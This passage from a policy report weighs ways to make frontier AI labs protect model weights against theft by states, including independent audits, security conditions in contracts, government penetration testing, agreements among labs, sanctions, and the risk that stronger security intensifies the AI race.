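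The accuracy of an audit depends a lot on who pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

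The experiment is unusually good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can change what companies do. Labs might not improve as much as the companies in the experiment did, because smoke is easier to measure than how well a lab would resist a spy agency. Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that can punish bad auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms.

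There may not be enough good auditors yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the government will have to do the checking at first because no private market exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that an earlier OpenAI proposal relied on audits and other checks whose methods do not exist yet. Even so, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and a rushed audit could give customers false confidence.

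An audit can help stop a state from stealing weights only if the lab fixes the weaknesses the auditor finds. It can also make the auditor a target, because someone who knows the weaknesses of several labs would be very useful to a spy. Auditors could reduce this danger by working on the labs' premises and taking no detailed records away.

### Conditions in government contracts

A government can refuse to buy from labs with weak security. This rewards good security without requiring it of every developer, and few other customers have a reason to pay extra for it.

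The Pentagon's experience suggests that it should not take contractors' word for their security. Since the end of 2017, companies that handle sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 requirements, and for years most assessed their own compliance. One contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself a score of 104 on a scale that runs from minus 203 to 110. An outside consultant later gave it minus 142. The company took almost a year to correct its official score, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

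The Pentagon has since created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began adding to contracts in November 2025 and plans to phase in over three years. Many contractors will need an outside assessment, which the Pentagon estimated would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years, not counting the security itself. Pentagon staff do the assessments for the highest level, which is aimed at state hackers. It is too early to know whether the scheme reduces theft.

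The defence authorisation act of December 2025 extends this approach to AI. It requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for contractors that build or host AI for it, covering risks such as insiders, supply chains and theft. These requirements are to build on existing schemes such as CMMC. The act also calls for NSA guidance on protecting AI technology from theft.

Government contracts alone probably won't pay for protection against a state. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if a lab earned the full $200 million in one year, that would cover only a fifth of the illustrative $1 billion annual cost of SL4. A lab that found a contract's security conditions too expensive could give up the contract. It could also build a secure system for the government and leave another copy of the weights less well protected, so the conditions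 would have to cover every copy.

### Public money for research and buildings

The government can fund security hardware that each lab would rather have its rivals pay for. Nevo wants it to fund research on tamper-resistant chips and on software that engineers can mathematically prove is secure. He also wants agencies to share some of the anti-tamper technology they already have.

The software research has a good precedent. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded mathematically verified software for drones and an unmanned helicopter in the 2010s. In one test, professional hackers started with control of the helicopter's camera software and still could not break into its flight controls. An AI data centre is far more complicated, so the same methods might protect only its most important parts at first.

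Public money can also cover fixed costs that deter a lab from investing in security. In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, a lab that first needed a $2 billion secure building would do better to spend nothing. If the government paid for the building, the lab would have a reason to spend $1 billion of its own, and the total cost to everyone would fall from $36 billion to $21 billion, including the building.

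For SL5, Nevo proposes data centres that the government owns and runs with private partners, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Taxpayers could reasonably ask why they should pay tens of billions of dollars to protect companies worth hundreds of billions. The government could recover some of the money by charging rent, or reserve the space for models whose theft would mostly hurt people outside the company.

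By comparison, an earlier draft from FRONTIER's sponsors would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, according to LawAI. The draft also called for studies of the security of weights and data centres (American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). It would have paid for useful preparatory work but not for construction.

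### Threat warnings and government testers

Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that a lab cannot learn on its own. Nevo proposes granting key staff security clearances faster, so that agencies can warn them about specific threats, and giving employees clear procedures for reporting suspicious approaches. He also wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Labs would have to fix serious problems quickly.

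Labs already hire private testers. In November, for example, OpenAI announced that the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems. But a private firm cannot legally do everything a spy agency does, and the lab decides what the firm may try.

Nuclear plants have faced mock attacks for decades. The tests in the 1990s found significant weaknesses at almost half the plants, even though the owners usually knew when the attacks were coming. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now runs these tests at least every three years. They are valuable because they can expose weaknesses even at a plant with perfect paperwork.

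Testing would cost little compared with a secure data centre, and would give managers evidence about their defences that they usually get only after a breach. The main difficulty is trust, because the NSA also breaks into foreign systems and might want to keep using a flaw it found in a lab's software. Foreign customers might also worry about what else the NSA's testers could see. A lab would need a firm promise that the testers will report every flaw they use.

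### Where a company's duty ends

American nuclear plants must defend themselves against terrorists but not against enemy countries. The exemption, 10 CFR 50.13, dates from 1967, when an opponent of a planned reactor in Florida argued that the plant should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission decided that plants did not need special protection against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", because defending the country was the government's job. A federal appeals court upheld the rule the next year.

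The NRC, which later took over regulating reactors, defines the attackers a plant must be able to stop. These include a well-armed, well-trained group that may have help from an insider. In 2007 the NRC left active defence against aircraft attacks to the military and other agencies, since a private security force could not realistically shoot down an airliner.

A similar rule for AI would excuse labs from defending against the attackers who most want their weights. The rule makes more sense for reactors because an enemy that bombed one would be openly starting a war, and American forces would try to prevent the attack and would respond if it happened. An intelligence service that steals weights may never reveal itself, and the military doesn't guard labs' networks. The government also can't shorten a lab's access list or limit its outgoing data without taking over much of the lab's daily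 work.

Labs and the government would do better to divide the work according to what each can do. A lab would control access, secure its hardware and monitor its network, regardless of the attacker. The government would provide intelligence, help with vetting, test the defences and respond to thefts. It could also pay part of the cost of going from SL4 to SL5.

This division also avoids giving labs a reason to overstate their attackers' capabilities. If labs were responsible only for attacks below OC5, a lab that lost its weights would want to blame a top-priority operation by a foreign state, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. A regulator should therefore judge the lab on whether it had the required protections, regardless of who the attacker was.

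### Agreements among labs

Labs could also agree to adopt strong security together, so that no lab falls behind for adopting it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Forum's executive director told Congress that it had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations, and asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export law (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

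Other industries' agreements have had mixed results. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and safety improved considerably over the following decades. But the inspectors also had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants down. They criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the big changes came after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

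The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme started without outside inspections or serious penalties. The researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members reduced pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. A security promise among AI labs could fail in the same way, because a lab could get the good publicity while leaving the work to its rivals. Sharing warnings about attacks is easier to sustain because it requires little from each lab and doesn't slow anyone's research.

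### Punishing thieves

Sanctions and prosecutions reduce what a thief can expect to gain. The table again uses Ebel and Mitra's model, in which a state values the weights at $2 billion and each attempt costs it $10 million. If there is also a 20 percent chance that someone exposes a successful theft, and sanctions would then cost the state $5 billion, the theft is worth $1 billion less to the state on average. All figures are illustrative.

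| Change | What the lab must spend to deter the state completely | What the lab can expect to lose if it spends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $39.1 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Each attempt costs the state twice as much | $19.1 billion | $19.1 billion |
| Sanctions halve the value of the theft | $19.1 billion | $19.1 billion |
| Both | $9.1 billion | $18.3 billion |

In the first row the lab is better off doing nothing, but with both changes it saves about $9 billion by deterring the state completely. Government action against attackers can therefore make a lab's own spending worthwhile. For example, publishing a state's exploits and hacking tools would force the state to replace them before trying again.

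Actual deterrence is much less predictable. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. The next year it threatened sanctions, and the two countries agreed not to steal business secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye saw break-ins by Chinese groups fall from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. The decline began before the agreement, and some of the groups may just have become harder to spot. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise.

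North Korea has kept stealing cryptocurrency despite years of severe sanctions, probably because it has little more to lose. China has more to lose, but it can also retaliate. The threat of punishment is weakest against secret theft, since a government can't punish a theft it never discovers.

### Could stronger security do harm?

Critics often say that security rules produce paperwork instead of protection. The grid and defence-contractor examples show that this is a real danger when companies decide what to protect or grade themselves. Realistic tests are the best remedy because they are harder to satisfy with paperwork and can reveal problems that nobody thought to put on the checklist.

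The cost of compliance could also protect large labs from competition. The July version of FRONTIER would have put the heaviest duties on roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. It would have required annual audits only for developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Most start-ups fall below that threshold, but strict security would still take a larger share of spending at the smaller companies above it. The illustrative $100 million a year for an SL4 security team would be about 30 percent of annual spending for a lab just above the threshold, but a tiny share for Anthropic. Smaller labs could share secure data centres, and those whose models are no more capable than free ones could be exempt.

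OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint from October 2026, recommends that governments require developers, companies that host models, and even users to secure the systems they control. It makes sense to include hosts because cloud providers hold weights too. But requirements this broad could give OpenAI an advantage over smaller rivals, which can't spread the cost over as many customers.

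Governments could also use security powers for purposes unrelated to security. June's export restrictions on Anthropic's models showed how quickly a government can cut a lab off from its customers. A government would have even more influence if it stationed officials permanently inside a lab or owned the lab's only secure data centre. It might learn about the company's plans, favour a rival or demand a version of the model without safeguards. Published rules, a right to appeal and inspectors whose authority covers only security would limit this, though a determined government would still have other ways to pressure a lab.

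The most far-reaching objection is that strong security could make the AI race more dangerous. *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, hardly anyone would spend much to build one. With perfect security, the first company or country to build a much more capable AI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Losing would also be worse, because the loser could no longer catch up by stealing.

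Better security can make a lab willing to spend more to gain a lead. Suppose a lead is worth $1 billion a month and would last a year if nobody stole the model, but only two months if a rival did. Winning is then worth $12 billion with good security and $2 billion without it. A lab that could spend $5 billion to raise its chance of winning by 50 percentage points would do so only with good security, because the extra chance would be worth $6 billion with it and $1 billion without it.

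One problem with this argument, according to the post, is that investors put $40 billion into OpenAI in one funding round even though states could almost certainly steal its models. Weak security has clearly not stopped the race, perhaps because investors expect to earn enough from customers before or despite a theft. The argument also leaves out the misuse of stolen models, and according to the post, the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

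Poor security can make racing worse too. If a lab expects rivals to steal each new model, its lead will be too short for it to pause when it finds a safety problem. A secure lead would give it time to slow down, though it might use the time to get further ahead. Theft would also spread power unevenly, since the most capable spy agencies would get the weights and most countries would get nothing.

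The worry about concentrated power still needs an answer, especially because secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to see what an AI company is doing. But leaving the weights easy to steal is a poor check on a powerful company. Outside audits, whistleblower protections and legal limits on how the company uses its models would be better, as long as the security rules allow them.

### How the measures compare

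The table includes liability and insurance alongside the measures discussed here.

| Measure | Failure it mainly corrects | Effect on a state | Main cost | Experience elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory security levels | Harm to outsiders; pressure from rivals | Large at SL4 or above, but years away | Slower research and higher costs for labs | Utilities listed too few critical assets until the rules set thresholds |
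| Outside audits | Hidden quality | Indirect | Fees, and another group with sensitive knowledge | Independent payment made pollution auditors more honest |
| Government contracts | Hidden quality; weak demand for protecting weights | Small, unless the contract requires SL4 | Higher prices; fewer bidders | Some defence contractors badly overstated their security |
| Public research and facilities | Each lab waits for others to pay | Potentially very large, but slow | Up to tens of billions of dollars in public money | Verified helicopter software withstood expert attacks |
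| Warnings and government testers | Labs know too little about state attacks and their own weaknesses | Direct, and possible soon | Modest spending; loss of privacy | Staged attacks exposed weaknesses at nuclear plants |
| Agreements among labs | Pressure from rivals | Small without enforcement | Low for sharing warnings, high for strict controls | Worked better for nuclear plants than for chemical companies |
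| Sanctions and prosecution | Low cost of trying to steal | Uncertain, and weak if the theft stays secret | Retaliation and lost trade | Chinese hacking fell for a time, then resumed |
| Liability and insurance | Harm to outsiders | Indirect, and limited by what a lab can pay | Lawsuits and premiums | Nuclear owners share the cost of accidents up to a cap |

Government testing and threat warnings offer the best value in the short term, because they deal directly with state attackers and can begin before new buildings or chips are ready. Agencies could start with a few willing labs, and the results would help regulators decide which protections to require.

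Mandatory security levels would probably change labs' spending the most, provided the penalties are large and an independent party checks compliance. Audits and contract conditions are cheaper and easier to introduce, but on their own they would do much less if they only confirmed that a lab had met SL3. Public research would take the longest to help and its results are the least certain, but it could lower the cost of meeting any later rule.
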